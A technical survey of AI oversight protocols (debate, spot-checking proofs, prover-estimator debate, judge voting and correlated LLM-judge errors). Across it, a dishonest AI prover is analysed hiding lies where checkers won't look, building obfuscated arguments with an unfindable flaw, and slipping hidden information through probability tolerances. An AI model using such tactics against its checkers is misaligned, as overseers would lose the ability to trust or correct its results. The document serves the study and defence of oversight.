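Chen and colleagues also give versions that need no cryptography and hold even if Alice has unlimited computing power. These versions use an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the checker reads only a few places in a long input. Because he reads so little, he only has to reject inputs that are far from every acceptable one.

The input here is the correct record of questions and answers, and a record is acceptable if it leads to Alice's verdict. If her verdict is false and the computation is α-robust, the correct record differs from every acceptable one in more than a fraction α of its entries, so the proof will almost certainly fail if the checker sees correct entries. The checker gets the entries from Alice, asks the judge to confirm her answers, and has her prove separately that those questions arise in the computation. These checks prevent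 her from combining truthful entries with a false total.

Questions that depend on earlier answers need another safeguard. Suppose a reviewer first asks which of 1,000 studies are relevant, then asks about the quality of the relevant ones. To confirm that Alice reports the right second-stage questions, the checker runs another proof of proximity on the first-stage answers. But this only shows that some record close to the correct one would produce those questions. Alice could switch between the many such records depending on where the checker looks.

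She therefore has to send a *checksum* of each stage at the start. This is a string chosen so that no two records within the allowed distance of the correct one share a checksum, which leaves her at most one nearby record to defend. A checksum only stops her from switching between nearby records, but it does so with certainty, while a commitment stops her from switching to any other record as long as the hash function is secure.

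### Judge calls, running time and rounds

The resources depend on the number of judge answers in the full computation, ℓ, the depth of its circuit, D, the length of the input, n, and the number of stages of questions, L. Chen and colleagues prove the following growth rates, shown here without constants and logarithmic factors:

| Version | Judge calls | Checker's running time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
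| No cryptography, questions fixed in advance | 1/α | αℓD + 1/α + n | D |
| No cryptography, L stages of questions | L/α | L·(αℓD + 1/α + n) | L·D |
| Cryptography, any order of questions | 1/α | 1/α + n | constant |
| Cryptography, judge follows a low-degree polynomial | 1 | n | log n |

In the versions without cryptography, the judge calls and the running time also grow in proportion to log(1/δ).

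The running time without cryptography contains two terms that move in opposite directions as α changes. The term 1/α reflects the number of entries to check, and αℓD comes from the messages that Alice sends and the checker has to process. A computation that is robust at α = 1% is also robust at any smaller value, so the checker can choose which α to use. For a million judge answers and a depth of 100, the terms are:

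| α used | αℓD | 1/α |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The sum is smallest at α = 1/√(ℓD), which is 0.01% here. If the judge is a person, 1% is better because it takes a hundredth as many judge calls. The checker's machine then does about as many steps as there are answers in the whole computation. The protocol by Guan and colleagues removes the αℓD term after one-time preprocessing of the circuit. It also guarantees that Alice's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the computation, while the versions in the table allow any polynomial growth. In the largest tests, she took about 60 times as long as a direct evaluation. The judge's answers were table lookups in those tests, so this ratio would be smaller with a slower judge.

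The version with a single judge call doesn't need robustness. Alice commits to two polynomials, G and F, where G(i) gives the i-th question and F(i) gives her answer to it. If the judge's answers follow a polynomial O, then F(z) and O(G(z)) should agree at every point z. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a single false answer makes F and O(G) differ almost everywhere. The checker picks a random z and compares F(z) with O(G(z)), which takes one judge call. If the two polynomials agree at no more than 100 million of the 2^128 points, the checker misses a false answer with probability at most about 3 in 10^31.

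The question at a random point is usually a mathematical blend of many real questions, which no person could answer. A database can be extended to supply an answer, but computing it for a single judge call generally means going through the whole database, unless somebody has built the extension in advance.

### When one answer decides the outcome

Suppose the claim is that all 10,000 steps of an argument are correct, but one is wrong. Alice can give a false answer for that step and compute everything else honestly. Her record is then consistent, so only a judge call about the false step can expose her. Checking 459 different steps at random has a 4.6% chance of finding the false one, and raising that chance to 99% takes 9,900 checks.

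Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, proved that no protocol with a single prover can avoid this problem for all computations. They worked in the random oracle model, an idealised setting in which everyone can query the same random function. No such protocol lets a checker verify every computation that queries the function with far fewer queries than the computation itself makes. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, point out that this is true even if the checker can interact with the prover and the prover has limited computing power.

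Goldwasser and Kalai avoid this obstacle by having the oracle attach a digital signature to each answer. Alice can then prove that her record contains only signed answers, so the checker needs no oracle calls and the computation needn't be robust. This suits a database that can sign thousands of answers automatically, but it doesn't reduce the amount of human judgement needed, because a person would have to answer and sign all 10,000 questions before Alice could write her proof.

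For robust computations without signatures, they construct a proof that Alice can write down once and update as she works. The checker needs a secret key that hides which answers he will test. They prove that a public, fixed checking procedure can't replace the key, even for a majority vote, unless it uses very long public setup data or about as many oracle calls as the computation itself. If Alice knows in advance which complaints the checker will read, she can put her lies in the others.

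### Is a second debater a safer assumption?

If Bob is capable, he points to the false step among the 10,000, so checking it takes only one judge call. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able AI systems with the right incentives, and that one of them must be truthful. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when developers don't know whether they can trust any AI system.

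The objection that debate needs a truthful debater is somewhat overstated, because Bob only has to want to win and be able to find Alice's mistake. Two copies of the same model also have similar abilities, although finding a flaw may be harder than hiding one. The objection is stronger when Bob stays silent, because the judge can't tell whether Alice made no error, Bob missed it, or the two colluded. Random checks catch widespread lies regardless of what any AI system wants.

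Random checks depend on the value of α, which the checker in these protocols has to take on trust. If a computation he believes to be 1% robust is only 0.01% robust, 459 checks can miss a decisive set of lies about 95% of the time. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating ρ from Alice's own answers. For the complaints, a checker could similarly require at least 5,100 positive answers instead of 5,001. Alice would then need at least 100 lies to claim a false majority, whatever the true count, but she could no longer defend a true majority of 5,050.

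A developer could also use both methods. Random checks would limit the damage if Bob fails, and Bob could point out single decisive errors that random checks would almost certainly miss.

### Can a task be made robust?

Chen and colleagues defend the robustness requirement by arguing that a result shouldn't depend on a few fallible human answers, much as Li and colleagues defend their limit on ρ. But many useful claims aren't robust. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of a claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Violating just one of J requirements makes the claim false, but checking one requirement at random finds the violation with a probability of only 1/J.

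Chen and colleagues suggest redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This reduces random mistakes by the judges, but it doesn't increase α. Suppose there are 100 different questions, and changing the answer to any one of them can reverse the verdict. However often each question is repeated, the copies of at least one make up no more than 1% of all the answers, and changing those copies reverses the verdict. If nine people answer each question, changing five of the 900 answers is enough, so α falls from about 1% to about 0.6%. Repetition also doesn't help with mistakes that all the judges share.

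Building redundancy into the argument works better. Alice could present five separate arguments of 20 steps each instead of one chain of 100 steps, with the rule that at least three must hold. If every argument contains a false step, she has to lie about at least three of the 100 answers to pass, and 152 random checks are enough to reduce the chance of missing every lie to 1%. But many conclusions don't have five independent arguments.

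Nobody has measured how many realistic oversight tasks are robust, and Chen and colleagues list this as an open question. The experiment by Guan and colleagues can't answer it, because they selected 50 images for which α was at least 1/8 in the smallest computation.

A judge who makes mistakes can also cause an honest Alice to fail. Chen and colleagues define the correct answer as whatever the judge says, so in their model she passes every check. But a human judge who independently misclassifies 1% of the complaints has about a 99% chance of disagreeing with her at least once in 459 checks. The checker can tolerate some disagreements if α is well above the judge's error rate. With α = 5%, allowing up to 11 disagreements in 459 checks keeps the chances of rejecting an honest list and of accepting a false one both below 1%.

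The protocols also require a description of the computation Alice is supposed to do. For the complaints, this is a simple count. For a legal contract, somebody would have to specify beforehand which questions determine whether it is sound and how their answers combine. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, Alice proposes the sub-claims herself. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a single-prover protocol could work for tasks the checker doesn't know how to do.

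## What if neither debater can find the flaw?

A capable Bob can spare the judge thousands of checks by pointing to the one false step in a long argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that an honest debater often can't find that step. They had people debate physics problems in front of judges who found those problems hard. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the mistake was. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

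### How to hide a flaw

A simple example comes from cryptography. Let N be the product of two different large primes that neither debater knows. A fast test shows that N isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the two primes.

Suppose Alice claims that N is prime. One of the two secret primes is smaller than √N, so she only has to argue that no number from 2 to √N divides N. She splits this range into 100 intervals and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Ninety-nine of these sub-claims are true. Bob knows from the test that one is false, but he doesn't know which, and neither does Alice. If he could name the right interval, then the right part of it, and so on, he could factor N.

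The same trick works for any false claim F, as long as Alice has a supply of statements that are about 50% likely to be true. She picks such a statement A and defends F with two sub-claims, A and A ⇒ F (which means "A is false or F is true"). Exactly one of them is false. If Bob questions A, she picks another statement B and defends A with B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. If A is false, exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on B. She can split A ⇒ F in the same way. After k levels there are 2^k sub-claims. Exactly one is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them.

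In ordinary language, Alice needs sub-claims that sound like what an honest debater would say and that would support her answer if true. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

### More rounds, judge calls or debater compute

After 20 rounds of halving, Alice's argument has 1,048,576 sub-claims at the bottom, and one is false. Bob has to guess at every level, so his chance of reaching it is about one in a million. Further rounds make the last sub-claim easier to judge, but each one halves that chance. Making more judge calls hardly helps, because a thousand calls have a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw, and a 99% chance takes more than a million.

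The judge can't reject every long argument in which many steps all have to hold, because honest arguments often look like that too. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest arguments about physics problems. Each contained at least 20 questions even though much of the argument was still to be filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a sub-claim to side with the honest debater. Almost every step in an obfuscated argument is correct, and Barnes and Christiano saw no reliable way to tell it from an honest one except to check enough steps.

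Debate can settle far fewer questions when neither debater can find the flaw. Debaters with unlimited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, but Barnes and Christiano expect debaters limited to polynomial time to settle only problems in MA, the class for which a debater can write out a complete proof that a randomised polynomial-time checker can verify.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem because Alice writes out every step in a form the judge can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why that may take too much compute. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps, and Alice has to write out all of them unless Bob knows which of the original 1,000 is wrong. If he does, she only has to expand that one, and 2,000 steps are enough.

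Giving the debaters more compute helps in milder cases. If the task is to find the best design, Alice may know that more work would probably turn up a better one. According to a reply in the comments on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Bob can usually win such a debate with extra resources, so a developer can check whether the answer flips when one side gets more compute. With N, however, searching gives Bob almost nothing until he finds the factor.

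The post also considers letting Bob set traps. He multiplies two primes he chose and asks a fresh copy of Alice which interval contains a factor. If she claims that none does, he can prove her wrong. This requires questions that Bob can answer but that Alice can't tell apart from the real ones. The idea doesn't work in general, because for some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, even one question with a known solution is hard to create.

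### Betting on the sub-claims

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true, and Alice decides which to examine next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review, where a reviewer who can't find a bug can still say which parts look doubtful and ask for tests.

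At the start, Alice states her answer and Bob gives a probability p that the claim is true. The protocol draws a random verdict with that probability and pays Alice a small amount if it matches her answer. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's p for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q sub-claims.
2. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim, which can depend on the answers to the earlier ones.
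3. The protocol draws random answers with Bob's probabilities and applies the aggregation rule, which returns 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". If Alice said that p was too low, she receives the result minus p. If she said it was too high, she receives p minus the result. If she said it was about right, she receives nothing.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim. It becomes the current claim, with Bob's probability for it as the new p.

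After d rounds, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for the last sub-claim, so Alice can't adapt the evidence to the course of the argument. The judge then decides the sub-claim, and the judge's answer replaces the random result in the payment rule, under which Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

The payments grow by a factor of ρ from each stage to the next. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the first payment is at most 1/256, the three rounds have scales of 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the judge's decision has a scale of 1.

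This growth protects an honest Alice. Suppose the claim is true but Bob gives it a probability of 20%. That lowers Alice's expected first payment by 0.8/256, so he saves about 0.003. Alice then says his figure is too low. If he gives honest probabilities for the sub-claims, the rule returns 1 and she receives 0.8/64 = 0.0125, four times what he saved. To avoid this, he has to misstate the sub-claims' probabilities as well. With ρ = 4, at least one of them must be off by 0.8/4 = 0.2, and Alice picks that one. The error can shrink to 0.05 and then to 0.0125 over the next two splits, but then the judge gives the true answer at full scale, and Bob still loses 0.0125.

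### Why a hidden flaw earns little

For N, Bob can say that exactly one of the 100 intervals contains a factor and that each interval is equally likely to contain it. He therefore gives each of Alice's sub-claims a 99% chance of being true, and gives a 0% chance that all 100 are true. If his estimates couldn't depend on earlier answers, he would have to treat the sub-claims as independent, which would leave a 37% chance that they are all true.

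Suppose Alice picks interval 41 and says that 99% is too low. If the judge could check the interval at once, she would have a 99% chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1% chance of losing 0.99, which averages to zero. Saying that 99% is too high also averages to zero. She can gain on average only if she knows something about where the factor is that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this precise with *computational indistinguishability*. They compare two lists of answers to the sub-claims, one with the true answers and one with answers drawn at random from Bob's probabilities. The lists are indistinguishable to Alice if no test she has enough compute to run can distinguish them noticeably better than guessing. When the answers are drawn from Bob's probabilities, no bet at those odds has a positive expected gain. Alice's choice of sub-claim and direction is a test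 she can run, so if the lists are indistinguishable to her, she can't gain noticeably more from the true answers than from the random ones.

This holds on average over many questions. Bob may be badly wrong about a particular question, as long as Alice can't tell which questions he gets wrong.

Bob also needs access to what Alice knows. A commenter on the post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) asked what happens if only Alice knows where the flaw is. Irving replied that both debaters are supposed to have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a stronger model, she may be able to steer the argument toward claims that Bob can't assess.

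### Stability and the main theorem

The original paper calls an argument *(ε, ρ)-stable* if changing each sub-claim's probability by less than ε, whatever the answers to the earlier sub-claims, changes the probability of the verdict by less than ρ·ε. In that version ρ had to be below 1, so errors had to shrink at every level, and the main theorem used ρ = 1/2.

This overlooks correlated doubts. Suppose three sub-claims are true and a majority vote decides the verdict, but Bob says there is a 2% chance that all three are false. His probabilities for each sub-claim and for the verdict are then all off by 2%, so the vote hasn't reduced the error. The definition doesn't cover this case, because once the first answer comes out false, Bob's probability that the second is true is 0 instead of 1, a difference much larger than ε.

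A July 2026 revision replaces this definition with ρ-stability, which limits the error in each sub-claim's overall probability and allows any correlation between the errors. Here ρ is again the fractional block sensitivity, which is at least 1 whenever some change in the answers could reverse the verdict.

The revised result has two parts:

- For completeness, Alice must be able to answer every sub-claim in her argument correctly, and the argument must be ρ-stable. An honest Alice then has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does and however much compute he has.
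- For soundness, neither condition is necessary. For every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob of limited size who keeps her average payoff below 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small slack s.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, Alice earns at least 1/256 per question by being honest, and lying on 5% of the questions lowers her average reward by 5% of that, or about 0.0002. The slack therefore has to be well below 0.0002, or she might still gain by lying.

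The theorem about training assumes training reaches a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy, Bob responds as well as he can, and Alice couldn't do noticeably better by committing to a different one. If each completeness condition holds for all but a fraction δ/5 of the questions, and both players are within δ/(5ρ^(d+1)) of their best payoffs, Alice gets less than a fraction δ of the questions wrong. For δ = 5%, the proof allows two percentage points of error for questions where a condition fails, one for Bob's slack and two for imperfect training.

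### What a smaller error costs

Each debate takes only one judge call, so most of the cost falls on Bob. His strategy is a circuit in which every gate may consult Alice's strategy. With the slack set to δ/(5ρ^(d+1)), the bound on its size is, up to a constant factor,

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² · ρ^(2d+2) / δ²,

where n is the length of the question. The factors differ greatly in how fast they grow:

| Change | Effect on the bound |
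|---|---|
| Question twice as long | 2 times larger |
| Error target δ ten times smaller | 100 times larger |
| Eleven sub-claims per split instead of ten | 8.8 times larger |
| Four levels instead of three, with ρ = 4 | 28 times larger |

The bound is polynomial in n and 1/δ. It is exponential in the depth d, but still polynomial in n if d grows only with log n. It is also exponential in the width q, because Bob must keep a probability for each of the 2^q possible combinations of answers. This factor was 2^(2q) in the original paper and is 2^(3q) in the revised proof. At width 10, q·2^(3q) is about 10^10, and at width 99, the number of papers in the earlier examples, it is about 10^91.

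Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but this is true only of how it grows when q is fixed. A claim that rests on three levels of three-way votes, with all sub-claims true (so ρ = 1.5), has 27 sub-claims at the bottom. For a question of 1,000 bits and δ = 1%, the formula gives an upper bound of about 3.5 trillion gates for Bob. The bound is smaller than the number of sub-claims at the bottom only from depth 118, where there are about 10^56 of them. A cleverer Bob might need far fewer gates than the bound.

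The proof that such a Bob exists doesn't give a practical way to build him. It starts with a Bob who considers all combinations of answers equally likely. Each step finds a test of Alice's that separates his probabilities from the truth, then adjusts the probabilities to pass that test. This process, called online gradient descent, ends after a limited number of corrections, so the resulting circuit is small. But every correction requires the true answers, which take exponential computing time to find. AISI suspects that exponential time is unavoidable without further assumptions and has asked researchers to prove this or find a counterexample.

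In practice, developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces a good enough Bob. The corrections also depend on Alice's strategy, so each change to Alice may require a new Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates to Bob for every update to Alice.

The theorem gives an approximation scheme for a fixed width, depth and ρ, if we measure only the size of the debaters. The bound on their size grows with 1/δ², so the scheme is fully polynomial in 1/δ. But it doesn't meet the definition of a scheme for oversight, because the error target applies to the average over a set of questions instead of to each claim, the result depends on training reaching equilibrium, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the Bob it requires. The theorem's conditions also have to hold on a larger share of the questions as δ falls. If 2% of the questions have no stable argument,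 the theorem can't guarantee an error below 10%, however much compute Bob gets.

The 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues has a guarantee for every claim, and honesty is the best strategy against any opponent. Cutting δ tenfold adds only a fixed number of runs, whereas in prover-estimator debate it makes the bound on Bob's size a hundred times larger. However, the protocol by Li and colleagues may need hundreds of judge calls per question. Both protocols stop Alice from benefiting from the argument about N. Li and colleagues reject the argument because an AND of 100 intervals has ρ = 100, while in prover-estimator debate Alice can make the argument but gains almost nothing from it.

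### Does the theorem assume the hard part away?

In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen them as a problem of completeness. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to do this without also rejecting honest arguments that are long and fragile. The theorem guarantees a win only for honest arguments that are already stable. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her 2020 post.

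Barnes thought obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because whatever the debaters know usually has a short and stable argument. Alternatively, a protocol might recognise when the debaters would be able to find a flaw if there were one. For example, mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma about primality tests is right, but not which interval contains a factor of N. The debaters could trust a long proof built from such lemmas even though a single error would invalidate it.

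Her example of knowledge that may lack a short, stable argument is unsupervised translation, where a model learns to translate without any translated examples. The model may be right about what a sentence means because of patterns across millions of sentences, with no list of reasons a person could check one by one.

Irving agreed with her assessment, and the post itself says the paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Irving also wanted more debates with human participants and new datasets designed to expose obfuscation, since he considered most experiments after 2020 too weak to detect it. Jacob Pfau, also in the discussion, replied that the result should matter to people who hadn't realised that obfuscation threatens only completeness. He also asked whether her concern was that proving a small Bob exists is too weak a result to be useful in practice.

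The theorem achieves more than having the judge ignore suspicious arguments, because nobody has to decide which arguments are suspicious, and an honest Alice with a stable argument still wins. But its practical value depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that stable arguments exist if every human judgement has enough independent evidence behind it, and the protocol can't check whether this is true.

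Barnes also observed that stability and compactness trade off against each other, and that what matters is how quickly a debate yields evidence about who is lying. She was commenting on the original definition, which excluded any argument whose errors can accumulate. The revised definition allows such arguments, but they can still be impractical. For three levels of ANDs, each with 99 parts, the reward for honesty is only 1/99^4, about one part in 96 million, and the factor ρ^(2d+2) in the bound on Bob's size is about 10^16.

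Pfau suggested testing how often stable arguments can be found by having debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another. Only the debaters could read the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different, correct proof, so an honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. It is unclear what independent evidence for such an argument would look like.

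### Improvements that AISI asks for

AISI has published a list of open problems about the original version of the protocol. Several concern Bob's compute. AISI asks whether researchers can remove any of the factors for depth, width, stability and error target, or prove them necessary, and whether another protocol could reach honest equilibria with a smaller compute advantage for Bob. It also asks for a better definition of stability, partly because the old one introduced the factor 2^q. The revision changed the definition, but the exponential dependence on the width remains.

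AISI would also like a protocol that works when Alice's estimates are rougher. In prover-estimator debate, she has to pick the sub-claim where Bob's probability is furthest from the truth, so an honest Alice needs accurate estimates for all of them. AISI wants to bring back counterarguments and cross-examination as well, which prover-estimator debate gave up. Bob can assign a low probability to a sub-claim, but he can't explain to the judge what is wrong with it.

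AISI also proposes aiming for honesty instead of correctness. The current theorem gives no guarantee for questions that the debaters can't answer with certainty. A weaker goal would be for Alice to give her best guess, which AISI tentatively defines as an answer whose mistakes she couldn't detect much better than chance with a small amount of extra computation. This goal might require less stability and less compute, but nobody has yet proved that prover-estimator debate can achieve it.

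## Which judge errors can repetition remove?

Debates that narrow a claim to one small question still need a judge to answer it, and most of the guarantees so far assume that the answer is correct. Real judges misread questions, get tired and disagree with each other. Repetition removes random mistakes but not consistent ones, so its value depends on how independent the judges' mistakes are.

### Majority votes

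Suppose each judge answers yes-or-no questions wrongly 10% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. If three judges vote, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, or when all three err, which adds 0.1%. Three votes therefore reduce the error from 10% to 2.8%. More votes reduce it further:

| Votes | Chance that the majority is wrong |
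|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% |
| 7 | 0.27% |
| 9 | 0.09% |
| 11 | 0.03% |

If a judge's error rate η is 10%, each extra pair of votes cuts the majority's error to about a third. In general, the majority of m votes is wrong with probability at most (2√(η(1 − η)))^m, which is 0.6^m for this judge. The number of votes needed to reduce the error to δ therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, but it rises sharply as η approaches 50%. Reaching δ = 1% takes five votes if η is 10% and about 130 if η is 40%.

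Voting lowers accuracy on a question that most judges get wrong. If each judge has a 60% chance of misunderstanding a question, a majority of nine is wrong 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 is wrong 98% of the time.

### False alarms

The protocol by Li and colleagues rejects Alice's answer after a single loss. As with the spot checks on customer complaints, this is too strict for a judge who sometimes errs. With ρ = 4, two levels of splitting and δ = 1%, the protocol needs 74 runs, each ending in a judge call. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true sub-claims, an honest Alice passes all 74 with probability 0.99^74, or about 48%, so the false-alarm rate is 52%. With three levels and 295 calls, it rises to 95%. Lowering δ adds calls, which raises the false-alarm rate further.

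Five votes on every sub-claim would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.07% but raise the number of judge calls from 74 to 370. It takes far fewer calls to ask four more judges only when the first rejects a sub-claim, and then go by the majority of the five. An honest Alice then faces a false alarm 0.04% of the time, and the extra judges add about three calls on average. A false claim still gets through less than 1% of the time. These figures hold only if the four extra judges err independently of the first.

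### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting in a computation where a single mistake ruins the result. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, slightly over a million. A language model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong has practically no chance of finishing without an error.

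Meyerson and colleagues had each model call make only one move. The prompt contained a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. For every move, they kept sampling responses until one answer had k more votes than any other.

We can calculate how reliable this rule is if we assume that the right answer competes with a single wrong one. For any sequence of votes that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead, swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the right answer k votes ahead and is ((1 − η)/η)^k times as likely. The odds that the right answer wins are therefore ((1 − η)/η)^k to 1. For η = 10% and k = 3, they are 729 to 1, which is an error rate of 0.14%. Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 1 − 2η on average, so a decision takes about k/(1 − 2η) votes, or 3.75 here. A fixed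 majority needs nine votes to do as well, because it can't stop early on easy questions.

Over T moves, the chance of any mistake is about T·(η/(1 − η))^k. Setting this equal to δ gives the lead required:

k = ln(T/δ) / ln((1 − η)/η), rounded up.

The expected number of model calls is about T·k/(v·(1 − 2η)), where v is the share of responses that pass a basic quality check. Multiplying by the price of a call gives the cost. For δ = 5% and v = 1, the formulas give:

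| Error rate per move | Lead k for 2^20 moves | Calls per move | Lead k for a thousand times as many moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 3.0 | 4 |

The total number of calls grows as T·log T, and the votes on a single move can run in parallel, so voting adds little latency. Total compute rises steeply if each call makes several moves, because two votes then agree only if their whole sequences of moves match. At an error rate of 1% per move, making 100 moves per call would double the total compute, and making 1,000 would multiply it by about 17,000.

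With a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, and k = 3, the system made over three million calls and completed the puzzle without a mistake. The model's errors were nearly but not fully independent. When it was run twice on 10,000 random moves, it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, however, one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Responses longer than about 700 tokens (fragments of words) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones. Meyerson and colleagues discarded responses that were too long or badly formatted. Before this filtering, the first two votes on a move were both wrong far more often than the one or two times expected if errors were independent.

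The result supports the formula when steps have a clear right answer and voters gain nothing by lying. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model its strategy in advance, and they note that choosing a strategy may involve uncertainty that voting cannot remove. Judging whether a research method is suitable is more like choosing a strategy than moving a disk.

### When judges disagree

Competent judges disagree on some questions. In an example from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, an AI system reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn and has to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Perhaps three-quarters of experts would say a particular study has such a flaw. The paper models this disagreement by giving each question a fixed probability of a "yes" answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* spells out the model's further assumption that all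 answers are independent, even repeated answers to the same question.

The result of the review is then random too. Alice claims the computation would return "yes" at least two-thirds of the time, and Bob claims it would do so less than a third of the time. The probability of a final "yes" must be a Lipschitz function of the judge's probabilities, with constant K. For a program that asks the judge one randomly chosen question and returns the answer, K is 1.

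The debate goes through the T steps of the computation in order:

1. Alice states the probability that the next answer is "yes", for example 0.75.
2. Fresh copies of Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two numbers and drop the whole part. The answer is "yes" if the result is at most 0.75. If either number is truly random, so is the result, which means that neither debater can fix the answer.
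3. Bob can challenge Alice's probability, which ends the debate. The judge then answers that one question many times. If the share of "yes" answers differs from Alice's figure by 1/(4d) or more, she loses. Otherwise she wins.
4. If Bob never challenges, the answer at the last step is the verdict.

Here d is a precision setting, equal to 150K rounded up, not the depth of a tree. The final test uses 192d²·log 100 samples. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* restates the protocol with the same constants. For K = 1, the tolerance is 1/600, so if Alice said 0.75, the share has to lie between about 0.7483 and 0.7517. With natural logarithms, the test then takes about 20 million samples, which is impractical when each sample means asking an expert about the caffeine study.

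The theorem is still informative because, for a given K, the number of samples doesn't depend on T. A dispute about a billion steps takes no more judge calls than one about a thousand. Checking every step would take longer as the computation grew, and each step would need more precision. The number of samples depends on K², so the protocol saves judge calls only if K is well below √T. The general bound, that K is at most about T, is too weak to guarantee this, so the saving depends largely on how the computation combines its answers.

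The constants are also far from the best possible. With d = 20K, the same proof shows that a true claim wins at least 59% of the time and a false one at most 44%, using about 350,000 samples for K = 1. The original constants give 60% and 40%. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper version of the bound in the proof, would reduce the number of samples to about 59,000. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, which the original paper recommends over its own. With the original constants, a single run can be wrong up to 40% of the time, so reducing the error to 1% takes about 130 runs, as with the judge who errs 40% of the time.

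The debaters have a harder task than the judge. At K = 1, an honest Alice must know each probability to within 1/1,200 at every step. The paper lists as an open problem whether less accurate debaters would suffice.

The tolerance also lets Alice shift every probability slightly in one direction without losing. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that she can use such shifts to convey information unrelated to the question, and that the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. It proposes testing for deviations that persist across several rounds.

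Taking more samples gives a more precise estimate of what judges think, but it doesn't show whether they are right. If three-quarters of experts wrongly believe that a sound study is flawed, an honest Alice has to report 0.75, and taking 20 million samples will only confirm that figure. The paper leaves open whether debate can work with a judge who answers some questions wrongly.

### Mistakes that judges share

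Suppose m judges each give a number, every judge's error has variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation c. The variance of the sum of the errors is mσ² from the individual judges plus m(m − 1)·c·σ² from the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

σ²·(c + (1 − c)/m).

Adding judges shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first, so the variance can't fall below c·σ². The effective number of independent judges is m/(1 + (m − 1)c), which can't exceed 1/c. If c is 0.2, the limit is five, and nine judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones and a hundred to about 4.8.

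This number describes the variance of an average and doesn't determine how often a majority is wrong. For example, judges might all be wrong on 5% of questions because they share a misconception, and err independently about 5.3% of the time on the rest, which gives each judge an overall error rate of 10%. A majority of three votes reduces the error rate to 5.8%. Nine votes reduce it to just above 5%, and no number of votes can reduce it below 5%. If all the errors were independent, nine votes would reduce it to 0.09%.

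### How much AI judges have in common

Developers often use panels of language models as judges, and several groups have measured how much their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people labelled each question, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The formula behind that figure gives at most about 2.6, however many such judges are added.

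The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 91% of the time. Kohli tried better ways of combining the votes, including weighting them by accuracy, but they closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

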